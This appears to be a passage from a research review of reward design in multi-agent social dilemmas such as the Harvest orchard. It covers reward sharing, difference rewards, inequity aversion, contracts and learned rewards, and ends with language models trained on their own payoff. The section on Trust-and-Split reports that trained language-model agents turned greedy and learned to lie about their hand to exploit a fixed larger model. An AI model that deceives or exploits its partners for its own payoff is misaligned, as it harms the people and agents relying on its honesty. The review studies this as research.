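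Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats a green one gets only 0.4 points at first, but more green mushrooms appear, other agents eat them, and every agent gets points again. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) had already pointed out that when everyone else eats red, the selfish choice is green, because otherwise the mushrooms would eventually run out. The later points from eating green arrive many steps afterwards and depend on what others eat, and PPO failed to connect them with the original choice. The agents that ate red earned fewer points than they would have by eating green.

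The better policies had also been trained on individual rewards. Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added the others one at a time. A lone agent gets 2 points from a green mushroom. In a pair, each agent gets 1, the same as the eater gets from a red one. The agents could therefore learn to eat green mushrooms while these gave them at least as much immediate reward as red ones, and they kept doing so in larger groups, where most of the benefit comes later.

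When Willis and colleagues then made these agents share rewards, the total fell slightly as sharing increased. This fits the diagnosis, since there was no conflict of interest for sharing to remove. However, these agents already ate more of the shared mushrooms, so the test doesn't show whether sharing would have helped the agents that were stuck on red.

The *SocialJax* experiments suggest that it might. In a version with somewhat different rules, Guo and colleagues report a return of 232 with individual rewards and 415 when each agent kept a third of its reward and gave away the rest. A short calculation shows how sharing can help agents that ignore delayed effects:

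| Mushroom | Eater's immediate reward, nothing shared | Eater's immediate reward, one third kept |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.33 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.5 |

With this much sharing, the mushrooms that are best for the group also give the eater the largest immediate reward, so agents no longer need to learn about regrowth. Reward sharing can therefore correct a learning failure as well as a conflict of interest, and better harvesting after sharing does not by itself prove that the agents had been selfish. This version of the environment may also contain a real conflict, since its Schelling diagram shows fear.

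### Same reward, different algorithm

How agents behave depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. In August 2026, Caftory and colleagues reported that DQN groups eventually recovered from over-harvesting, while PPO groups with the same reward for their own apples never did. The DQN groups needed far more training steps to reach stable behaviour.

The researchers suggest this happens because PPO learns only from fresh play, which contains few examples of restraint once a group has become greedy. Giving PPO a store of older play, or starting it from the recovered DQN policies, would test this explanation.

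The comparison has a serious weakness because the published DQN result comes from a single run. In the original 2017 experiment, harvests recovered because the DQN agents knocked one another out of the game, so a recovery doesn't show that agents have become less selfish.

The learning rule also mattered in an experiment by Duque and colleagues, in which five agents shared an orchard with two exploiters. In the recorded episodes, agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that adjusts learning to favour actions that benefit both sides, kept more apple patches alive for longer than PPO agents did. This was true even when the PPO agents were trained on the sum of everyone's rewards. A learning algorithm can therefore fail to produce restraint even when the group's reward favours it.

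So it is too strong to claim that rewarding agents for their own harvest is enough to make them selfish. The training reward and the rules of the game determine which policies score well, but the algorithm, the starting policies and chance affect which of those policies the agents learn. PPO does not explain all of the over-harvesting, since both algorithms led to it and the Schelling diagrams show that defecting in the orchard often earns an agent more reward than cooperating. There is strong evidence that agents have an incentive to over-harvest, but much weaker support for the claim that this incentive determines which policies they end up with.

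### Measurements that mislead

Untrained agents can look restrained because they are bad at finding apples. In the 2017 experiment, the trees were healthy while the agents still moved almost at random. To tell restraint from clumsiness, researchers can check which apples an agent eats. Eccles and colleagues scored each eaten apple by the number of other apples within two squares, up to a maximum of three. A restrained agent should eat quickly in dense patches and have a high average score, while a clumsy one eats slowly everywhere and should score about the same as if it picked apples at random.

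Equality is no better as a sign of cooperation, because equally fast agents can destroy an orchard and still end up with equal shares. Eccles and colleagues report high equality throughout training, even though their selfish agents emptied the orchard early. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also reports high equality for every method it compares, including two that left hardly any apples.

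Total return can mislead too, because it often rises before a collapse. An agent gains at first by taking more apples, but everyone loses once the others do the same. In the same 2026 comparison, return peaked early for the two methods that stripped the orchard, while the group that harvested sustainably improved slowly and ended near that peak. A researcher who stopped training at the peak would have favored the two methods that depleted the orchard.

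Counting the apples left on the trees avoids some of these problems, but a high count can also mean that agents harvest too little. In the *SocialJax* experiments, agents with a strongly altruistic reward scored 37.67 on this measure, compared with 23.68 for agents with a team reward. But the altruistic agents' return was only 255, compared with 420 for the team-reward agents. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may leave apples for others to pick, and in extreme cases nobody picks any.

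When fewer agents do the work, it can mean either free-riding or a division of labour, and the total amount of work helps distinguish them. For the cleaning game in *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues calculate an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. Five equal contributors give 5, and two give 2. This number fell over time for nearly every language model. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 still cleaned almost as much in total and kept their returns high, which suggests a division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned less in total and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

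### How to attribute selfishness to a reward change

Willis and colleagues' experiments contain many of the parts of a good test, including nine levels of reward sharing, five independent runs and a single-agent stage. However, all of their altered rewards made agents care more about the others. A fuller test would also make rewards more selfish:

1. **Use the same starting policies.** Train agents alone on the original reward until they harvest well, then put copies of them into groups. Begin every condition from the same saved copies. Repeat the experiment with groups that already strip the orchard, because the starting point can affect the result.

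2. **Change only the reward.** Keep the map, algorithm, group size and amount of training the same. One condition should continue with the original reward for just as long, to reveal changes that come from extra training alone. Each altered reward needs its own run from the saved policies, because moving one group through a series of rewards mixes the effect of the reward with that of longer training.

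3. **Test several strengths in both directions.** Agents could keep all of their reward, half of it, 0.29 or an equal share. In the other direction, the reward could subtract a quarter or half of the others' average harvest. Group size matters here. Seven agents may already empty the orchard on the original reward, leaving little room for a more selfish reward to make things worse. Groups of four stayed healthy in Willis and colleagues' experiments, so they are better for testing that direction.

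4. **Include a single-agent control.** Train a lone agent for the same number of steps. If it ruins the orchard with the original reward, the training method is at fault. If the altered reward includes a bonus, as the Farmers' did, train a lone agent on that too. An agent that depletes its trees with nobody to exploit is not being selfish.

5. **Train many groups independently.** Extra test episodes with the same trained agents cannot replace extra training runs. If four of five runs collapse under one reward and one of five under another, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. With eight of ten against two of ten, the figure is about 2%.

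6. **Count last apples.** Record how often an agent eats the last apple in a patch and how often it has the chance. Twelve last apples from 15 chances indicate much less restraint than twelve from 60. Leave out the end of each episode, when even a lone agent has little reason to save an apple.

7. **Evaluate every policy on the original reward.** Switch off learning and count the apples each agent eats, ignoring bonuses and transfers. Then place one agent trained on the altered reward in a group trained on the original reward. Compare its harvest, and everyone else's, with what they were before the swap.

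The last step distinguishes selfish policies from incompetent ones most directly. If the new agent eats more than the one it replaced and the others lose more than it gains, its policy is selfish in that group. If it eats less and the others do too, its policy is poor. Repeating the swap in groups trained on the altered reward would show whether the policy also benefits an agent when the others are like it.

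The pattern across all the conditions then indicates what the reward change did:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents take more last apples as rewards become more selfish and fewer as sharing increases, and the swap benefits the new agent | The reward change made the agents more selfish |
| Agents take more last apples whichever way the reward changes | Changing the reward disrupted what the agents had learned |
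| A lone agent with the altered reward also strips its trees | The altered reward encourages depletion, or the agent has learned badly |
| Results vary more between runs than between rewards | Chance or poor exploration matters more than the reward |
| The effect appears with PPO but not with DQN | The effect depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward |

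## Reward changes that restore restraint, and how they fail

Willis and colleagues revived a stripped orchard by lowering each agent's self-interest weight to about 0.3. Each agent then earned partly from apples that it had no hand in growing or saving. Other researchers have tried to charge agents more exactly for the damage they do, to penalise unequal harvests, to let agents pay one another, or to learn a reward from examples of good and bad episodes. (Advantage Alignment, which also kept apple patches alive, changes the learning rule and leaves the reward alone.)

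### Paying an agent for the difference it makes

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the difference reward. It pays each agent the group's total minus what the total would have been without that agent's action:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

In the apple calculation, taking an extra apple that reduces the group's future harvest by C apples changes the group's total by 1 − C. Leaving the apple would not change the total, so the difference reward is also 1 − C, however many agents share the orchard. The table compares this reward with those from earlier sections for a group of seven.

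| Future apples lost (C) | Individual reward, 1 − C/n | Team reward, (1 − C)/n | Difference reward, 1 − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.93 | +0.07 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.57 | −0.29 | −2 |
| 10 | −0.43 | −1.29 | −9 |

The team reward G also has the right sign, but the other agents' apples obscure the effect of an agent's own actions. In the difference reward, Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ, those apples appear in both totals and cancel. Because G₋ᵢ does not depend on what the agent actually did, anything that adds a point to Dᵢ also adds a point to G, so an agent can't gain by harming the group.

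A designer cannot observe G₋ᵢ directly and has to simulate the rest of the episode with the action left out, because the apples that fail to grow may be hundreds of steps away. Twelve agents take 12,000 actions in 1,000 steps, and each simulation runs for 500 steps on average, so one episode requires six million simulated steps. Repeating the simulations to average out randomness in regrowth would add more.

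The simulation must also predict what the neighbours would have done. If a neighbour would have eaten the spared apple with probability q, the difference reward shrinks to (1 − q)(1 − C). For C = 3 and q = 2/3, it is −0.67 instead of −2, which still favours restraint. In a group that strips every patch, q = 1 and the difference reward is zero, because one agent's restraint changes nothing. A correctly calculated difference reward therefore gives that agent no incentive to spare apples.

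Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried a related approach in Harvest, the 2018 version of the orchard. Their agents estimate how different their surroundings would look if another agent had been absent. Predicting a whole picture would be impractical, so each agent compresses what it sees into a short list of features and trains a network to predict the next list from the previous list and everyone's actions. It then removes one agent from the network's input and measures how much the prediction changes. The result, a number between 0 and 1, scales the removed agent's reward when the others compare their own rewards with it.

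This prediction takes much less computation than a full counterfactual, but it is also much weaker. It covers a single step, so it misses nearly all the lost regrowth, and it measures the size of an agent's effect but not whether the effect was good or bad. Four agents trained this way with A3C collected 685.5 points in total, compared with 622.2 under the plain reward. With PPO, the two rewards gave almost identical results.

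### Penalties for unequal harvests

The most influential repair comes from an economic model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents in 2018. Apples arrive at different moments for different agents, so they first gave each agent a running score that fades with time:

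eᵢ(t) = γλ·eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here λ sets how fast old rewards fade. Each of the N agents then learns from its own reward minus two penalties:

uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1))·Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1))·Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The researchers call the α term envy and the β term guilt. Envy applies when an agent is behind, and guilt applies when it is ahead. The researchers' strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

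Suppose one of five agents has a running score of 10 and the other four have 4 each. With those weights, the leader loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 per step to guilt. If the others have the envy term, each loses 5 × 6/4 = 7.5 per step. Hitting the leader with the beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the leader, whose score drops to −40, which ends the envy penalty. Agents with the envy term therefore have a strong incentive to punish whoever is ahead.

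Guilt should help because an agent that harvests faster than the others loses reward immediately, long before the missing apples would have grown, so it doesn't have to work out the delayed effects of overharvesting. In the orchard, however, guilt helped only slightly. Hughes and colleagues explain that the signal is noisy because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly. An agent that picks carefully in a rich patch can lose reward for being ahead, while five agents that strip the orchard at the same speed receive no penalty.

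Envy worked far better than guilt in the orchard, even when only one of the five agents had it. The fines arrived just when an agent over-harvested, which taught it to stop. Hughes and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that guilt can sustain cooperation once several agents cooperate, as they do early on in Clean Up, whereas envy can start cooperation in a group of defectors, as in the orchard. But the fines removed a lot of reward, so the group's total reward greatly understates how many apples it ate.

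Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi did not reproduce the small benefit from guilt when they repeated the test with A3C and four agents. Agents with the guilt term earned 494.7, about a fifth less than agents with the plain reward. There were only five runs per method, but the result is poor support for the common summary that inequity aversion makes agents ashamed to over-harvest. Agents with the guilt term are also easy to exploit, and Hughes and colleagues found that the term worked only when most of the group had it.

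Inequity aversion has another weakness when agents earn different rewards for the same apple. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested ten DQN agents in an orchard where five earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. If one agent from each group eats 20 apples, the first has 30 points and the second has 10, and the formula penalises the second for being behind even though both behaved identically. In the experiment, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With a related reward that penalises any departure from equal shares, the low-reward agents kept moving but aimed the beam at the high-reward ones.

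Demir and colleagues made three corrections:

- **Normalised scores.** Each agent's running score becomes (e − lowest so far)/(highest so far − lowest so far), so the comparison is between how well each agent is doing by its own standards.
- **Individual weights.** Agents with more power over the orchard, such as those with a wider beam, get larger penalties for inequality.
- **Local information.** An agent reads the scores of agents in view and picks up their most recent estimates for everyone else, so it doesn't need constant access to the whole group.

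With these changes, both types of agent harvested actively, fired less and spread their eating more evenly over the episode. The designer still has to choose the individual weights by hand. After normalising, 30 points for one agent and 10 for another can count as perfectly fair, which also hides a difference some designers will care about.

Fairness can be combined with a direct concern for others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a 2022 conference paper that went online in 2026, does this with one formula for two agents:

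U = (w·R_self^ρ + (1 − w)·R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight w works like the self-interest weight, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, so with w = 0.5 a split of 100 and 0 is worth as much as a split of 50 and 50. At ρ = 0.6 the unequal split is worth only 31.5. The formula uses each agent's future returns instead of its past rewards, so it doesn't penalise agents for harvests they can no longer change.

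In a single-seed run of Harvest, two agents with w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6 together earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with a team reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. Altruism seems to account for most of the improvement. Making agents more altruistic by lowering w reduced the collapse and eventually removed it, whereas strengthening their preference for equality by moving ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference in a group of five. Even at ρ = −10 the decline did not quite disappear, because agents in this game can easily reach equal shares without restraint.

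Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to inequity aversion for a different reason. Its penalties depend on running scores, so the same action in the same orchard can earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier. This breaks the assumption of fixed rules that convergence proofs rely on. Xu and colleagues keep the rewards unchanged and instead change what the group maximises, weighting each agent's gains by 1/(its expected return)^α, with a small constant to keep the denominator positive. At α = 0, every apple counts equally. At α = 1, an apple for an agent expecting 25 counts about four times as much as one for an agent expecting 100. As α grows, only the worst-off agent matters.

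The exact form of their method never lowers the group objective from one update to the next, and it converges to a point where no agent could raise that objective by changing only its own policy. A group that strips every patch might also meet that condition, for the same reason that the difference reward is zero at q = 1. The proofs also require positive rewards, so they don't cover the 50-point fine.

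### Binding contracts

Unlike inequity aversion, which builds a preference into every agent, payments leave agents selfish but change which actions are in their interest. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let one agent propose a contract before the game starts. If every agent accepts, the contract transfers reward between them whenever its conditions are met; otherwise, they play the ordinary game. Agents under a contract can still take any action, but they can't avoid the payments it triggers.

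In their Harvest contract, an agent that eats an apple with fewer than four others within a radius of five pays θ, split equally among the other agents. The proposer chooses θ between 0 and 10. In the apple sum, the taker's reward becomes

1 − C/n − θ

With seven agents and C = 3, any θ above 0.57 makes it better to leave the apple. If θ equals the harm to the others, C(n − 1)/n or about 2.57, the taker nets exactly 1 − C, as with a difference reward. The contract needs no simulation because it replaces the counterfactual with a simple rule about nearby apples, but that rule can also block harvests that would help the group. If it applies to an apple with C = 0.5, a θ of 2.57 stops the agent from eating it, although the group would have gained half an apple.

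Christoffersen and colleagues proved that when every agent can see the whole game and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. Voluntary gifts cannot guarantee that total, since an agent can always withhold its gift once the other has done its part.

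The proof depends on the proposer maximizing its own reward. Suppose four agents would earn 50 each without a contract and 400 in total with the best contract. The other three will accept any deal that leaves them with 50, so the proposer can collect 250 and earns the most by making the total as large as possible, while the others gain nothing. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve this, because the best total is then no longer guaranteed.

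Agents also have to learn how to behave under a contract before they can judge whether to sign it. Ordinary training did poorly at this in Harvest, so Christoffersen and colleagues spent 90% of training on randomly chosen contracts and only then taught the agents what to propose and accept. With four and eight agents, contracts trained this way at least matched a single controller trained to run the whole group, and beat gifts and separate selfish training. With two agents, selfish training did best, since the map was large enough for them to avoid each other. The agents received a short list of facts, such as the position of the nearest apple, instead of a picture, and had no beam.

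### Tokens, and rewards that change size

Peer incentives let agents send each other rewards or penalties as they play, without a signed agreement, often as tokens with a fixed value x. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* shows why that fixed value is a problem, using a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

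For MATE, a method that exchanges such tokens, cooperation is the better choice if the token value x is at least as large as both the victim's extra loss (here 1) and a third of the defector's extra gain (here 1/3). A token worth 1 is therefore just enough. Multiplying all the environment's rewards by the same factor doesn't change the dilemma, but it does change the token value required. If the rewards become ten times larger, the token must be worth at least 10, so a token worth 1 no longer makes cooperation the better choice. If the rewards become ten times smaller and the token is still worth 1, agents may prioritize collecting tokens over the game's own rewards.

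Many learning algorithms rescale returns to a standard size, but *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* explains that this does not solve the problem, because it leaves the ratio between the token and the reward unchanged. A token that has become ten times too small is still ten times too small after rescaling.

The paper's own method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with a difference in rewards:

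1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the result.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply that it has itself sent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the lone defector reports 0. Its victim, which has been averaging −3, replies −3 − 0 = −3. This swaps their rewards, leaving the defector with −3 and the victim with 0. When both cooperate or both defect, their rewards don't change.

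| | Both cooperate | Victim | Lone defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Token worth 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Rewards × 10, token worth 1 | −8 | −29 | −1 | −20 |
| DRIVE | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Rewards × 10, DRIVE | −10 | 0 | −30 | −20 |

With DRIVE, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does, and multiplying all the rewards by ten makes no difference to that.

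Suppose an agent in the orchard eats an apple beside two neighbours whose rewards average 0.1 and 0.3 per step. They reply with −0.9 and −0.7, so the eater keeps 0.1 of its one-point reward, while the neighbours gain 0.9 and 0.7. The exchange reduces the incentive to eat any apple near neighbours, whether the patch is full or nearly bare, because it doesn't take regrowth into account.

Even so, DRIVE worked in a twelve-agent version of Harvest, over 20 runs per method. With ordinary rewards, MATE kept the orchard going slightly longer than DRIVE. In other tests, the rewards changed during training. They rose gradually to five times their original size, decayed to about 2%, increased in steps, or swung up and down. The first three changes left DRIVE largely unaffected. Its performance dipped when the swings brought the rewards close to zero, then recovered. MATE coped only with the gradual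 rise.

These tests changed all agents' rewards by the same factor. DRIVE compares raw rewards, so it could misjudge agents that earn different amounts per apple, just as the original inequity aversion does. It also relies on honest replies. The sender uses the lowest reply it receives, so one neighbour that falsely reports a very low average can impose a large penalty on an agent that has done nothing wrong. If no agents take part, they all receive just the plain reward.

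### Learning the reward from whole episodes

In all these methods somebody has to decide in advance which behaviour to reward or punish. Caftory and colleagues avoid this with Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, which only needs to know which of two complete episodes went better. It adapts a technique that researchers use to train single agents from human preferences, and works in a loop:

1. The agents play an episode, each choosing actions from its own limited view.
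2. A social metric, such as efficiency, gives the whole episode a score.
3. The program compares pairs of stored episodes and marks the one with the higher score as preferred.
4. A neural network that all the agents share learns to assign a reward to each combination of observation and action, so that preferred episodes add up to more. Pairs with a larger gap in score count for more.
5. Each agent updates its policy on the rewards that the network predicts for its own actions, and the loop begins again.

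The network converts the two sums into a probability that episode x is the better one:

P(x preferred to y) = exp(sum for x) / (exp(sum for x) + exp(sum for y))

If the sums are 12 for x and 10 for y, the predicted probability that the metric prefers x is 0.88. If the metric prefers y, training lowers the rewards that raised x's sum. When agents ate isolated apples in x but not in y, the network can learn to assign a lower reward to eating them, even though it was never given the regrowth rule.

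In the joint-episode version, the sums cover the actions of all agents. In the local-trajectory version, the network compares one agent's record from each episode, and each record gets the label given to its whole group. An agent that took the last apple in every patch still gets a favourable label if the other agents did well enough.

Both versions stopped PPO groups from over-harvesting. The joint-episode network predicted a lower reward for eating an apple with no others around it than for eating one with apples on all four sides. The local-trajectory network's predictions did not differ significantly between these cases, yet its agents did about as well on the social metrics. So predicting lower rewards for isolated apples may not be what restored restraint. Caftory and colleagues suggest that the stored episodes may instead have helped by preserving examples from before the collapse,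 which PPO alone would have discarded.

When efficiency was the only goal, equality steadily declined under the local-trajectory version. Efficiency doesn't depend on who eats the apples, so the metric didn't penalize the decline. Retraining with efficiency multiplied by equality as the goal kept equality high in both versions without lowering the harvest, though the groups over-harvested more at first. The same approach worked for peace and sustainability.

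The evidence covers one game, with five runs per setting and agents that were all alike. The judge was a formula that saw each complete episode and was always accurate and consistent, whereas people comparing videos of orchards would make mistakes and change their minds. The method is also limited by the quality of the metric.

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* tests a similar method under disruption, in the small orchard with two agents and one tree. The researchers recorded 500 episodes of random play, removing apples halfway through each one. They ranked the episodes by how well the group coped, based on apples eaten, apples left, inequality and the time each agent went without food. They inferred a reward from this ranking and added it to each agent's reward for its own apples.

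The researchers compared 27 variants of the reward. Several scored well on resilience because the agents barely harvested, so the researchers chose a resilient variant that also produced a large harvest. In new tests, they removed apples, slowed regrowth and made one agent move at random for a while. Agents with the chosen reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, much less often than agents with the plain reward. On a larger map with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents with the plain reward, and harvested about a third more apples.

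This is the best evidence here that a repaired reward can still work when the orchard itself changes. But the successful variant used six hand-picked features, such as the number of apples near each agent, and every agent could see the entire map.

### Choosing between the repairs

| Repair | Information it needs | How agents can exploit it | If the environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | A simulation of regrowth and of the other agents | They can't gain at the group's expense if the simulation is right | The simulation has to change too |
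| Inequity aversion | Everyone's running score | Defectors profit from agents that have only the guilt term | Fails when agents earn unequal amounts, unless scores are normalised |
| Contracts | Who ate which apple, and a way to enforce payment | The proposer can keep the whole gain | The rule and the price may no longer fit |
| Fixed tokens | Messages between neighbours | Agents can withhold tokens | Fails when rewards outgrow the token |
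| DRIVE | Neighbours' rewards and averages | One false reply can penalise an honest agent | Withstands rescaling that affects everyone equally |
| Multi-Agent Reward Prediction | Complete episodes and a reliable judge | In the local version, a greedy agent shares the credit for a good episode | Untested outside one game |

Multi-Agent Reward Prediction is attractive when one designer trains all the agents in a simulator, because the designer can collect every reward and rank every episode without worrying about false reports. It is especially attractive when the goal is easier to measure than to translate into a reward for each step. If the agents belong to different owners, hidden rewards and dishonest replies become serious problems. Contracts suit that case better because a payment can depend on something others can check, such as eating an apple in a sparse patch, although somebody still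 has to enforce the contract.

The experiments don't establish a best method. They differ in group size, map, algorithm and whether agents have a beam, and they mostly compare a new reward with the plain one, a team reward or inequity aversion. They don't compare it with the obvious alternative, reward exchange at the self-interest level, which has only one number to adjust. Until someone does, a designer who can see every agent's reward has good reason to try simple reward sharing first.

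## Language models trained on their own payoff

The agents in earlier sections began training with random networks, so they had no existing habits. A language model already has habits from human writing and from its developers' later training, and it often cooperates in simple games from the start. If a developer then rewards it only for its own payoff, the training might leave those habits intact or gradually weaken them.

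### Three games for two players

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The researchers called the two actions A and B and never named the game, since the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values.

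The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both say simultaneously how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the game scales both down proportionally.

The players earn the most together if they tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins. The winner then gets 100 points and the loser gets none, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, so each averages 27.5. A player with the losing hand who asks for all ten therefore gains 5 points but lowers its partner's score by 50.

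Under the reward-exchange formula, where s is the share of its own reward that a player keeps, grabbing changes the player's training reward by 5s − 50(1 − s), which is positive only if s is above 0.91. In theory, the incentive to grab would disappear if each player gave away a tenth of its reward. Piche and colleagues compared two simpler settings, in which agents learned either from their own payoff or from the sum of both players' payoffs.

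### Greedy play in all three games

The models were trained with a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models. It runs several games from the same random starting conditions and makes an agent's actions more likely if they led to a higher return than in the other games. Each model played against the current version of itself.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games when trained on their own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, which are harder, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. The prisoner's dilemma therefore gives the clearest evidence that training removed a cooperative habit, because Llama and Gemma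 had little successful cooperation to lose in the harder games.

In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for as much as possible of everything, even items that their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. They had exchanged the information they needed to cooperate, so confusion about who valued the coins more is unlikely to explain their demands.

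To see how the two rewards compare, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times with each and then paired the resulting agents in Trust-and-Split:

| First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |

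These figures can be read as a small Schelling diagram. If an own-payoff agent replaces one of two cooperators, it earns 50.6 where the cooperator earned 49.9, and the partner's earnings fall from 49.9 to 17.5. It gains 0.7 and its partner loses 32.4, so its policy is selfish in the sense used for the orchard. Fear is much stronger than greed here, because an agent with a greedy partner earns 27.5 by being greedy too and only 17.5 by cooperating.

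Own-payoff training also led to lying when the opponent could not adapt. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, which they set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit the larger model. Sometimes the agent claimed that its hand had won because scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result after about 150 steps. Both opponents are old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models with more time to reason might not be fooled by such a crude trick.

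### Rewarding reciprocity

Summing the payoffs produced cooperators that greedy agents could exploit. Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate with cooperators and defend themselves against everyone else, so they used Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It had already helped agents preserve apple patches in the open orchard.

An action's advantage is the amount by which the return that follows it beats what the agent would normally expect from that point. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

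A₁(t) + β·γ·A₂(t)·Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ·A₁(k), summed over all earlier steps k < t

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, γ discounts older steps and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well things have gone for the agent recently. The extra term favours actions that help the partner when things have gone well, and actions that hurt the partner when things have gone badly.

Suppose an agent considers a concession that costs it 2 (A₁ = −2) and benefits its partner by 3 (A₂ = 3), with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, the discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and the total is −2 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.71 = 2.6, so training makes the concession more likely. If its last two advantages were both −1, the total is −6.6, so training makes the concession less likely. The agent learns something close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies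 the partner's last move.

Duque and colleagues derived the rule by assuming that the partner is also learning to raise its own return and favours actions that have led to high returns. An agent can then influence what its partner learns by rewarding cooperation. The researchers also proved that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it won't push agents out of an equilibrium they have already reached, good or bad.

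When training language models, Piche and colleagues drew half of the agent's opponents from its earlier versions so that it wouldn't adapt only to its latest version. In Split No-Comm, the resulting agents earned an average of 109.8 with one another, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 41.6 with one another. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, a much smaller gap than when cooperators faced greedy agents. They also exploited the cooperators somewhat, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. When the researchers trained a new agent on its own payoff against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because cooperation gave it the highest payoff.

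Setting β to zero brought greedy play back in every run, even when the older opponents were kept. This is good evidence that the extra term produced the cooperation. But β needs careful tuning, because if it is too large, agents can inflate the term by doing badly themselves, since a poor record multiplied by a bad result for the partner gives a positive number.

The method is also unstable. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. In the failing runs, the probabilities the model used to generate text diverged from those the training program calculated, and the language gradually degraded. With another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The evidence for this remedy therefore covers one model family, compared with three for the evidence that own-payoff training makes models greedy.

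Retaliation is also simpler with one partner than with many. In a two-player game, an agent can punish just the player that cheated it, but an agent that strips an orchard in revenge hurts everyone, including players who limited their own harvest.

### Frontier models in the orchard

Many users state a model's goal in the prompt instead of retraining it. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues reported how eight recent models behave under such a prompt in OpenHarvest, the orchard game with hidden rules. The prompt told each agent that only its own points counted and that a patch eaten bare would produce nothing more. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. Each agent carried a short list of lessons from one trial to the next.

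Every team emptied the orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 13.5 points per agent, followed by GPT-6-Sol with 10.2. The other six models earned between 8.3 and 9.3, close to the score of a scripted agent that eats every apple as soon as it can.

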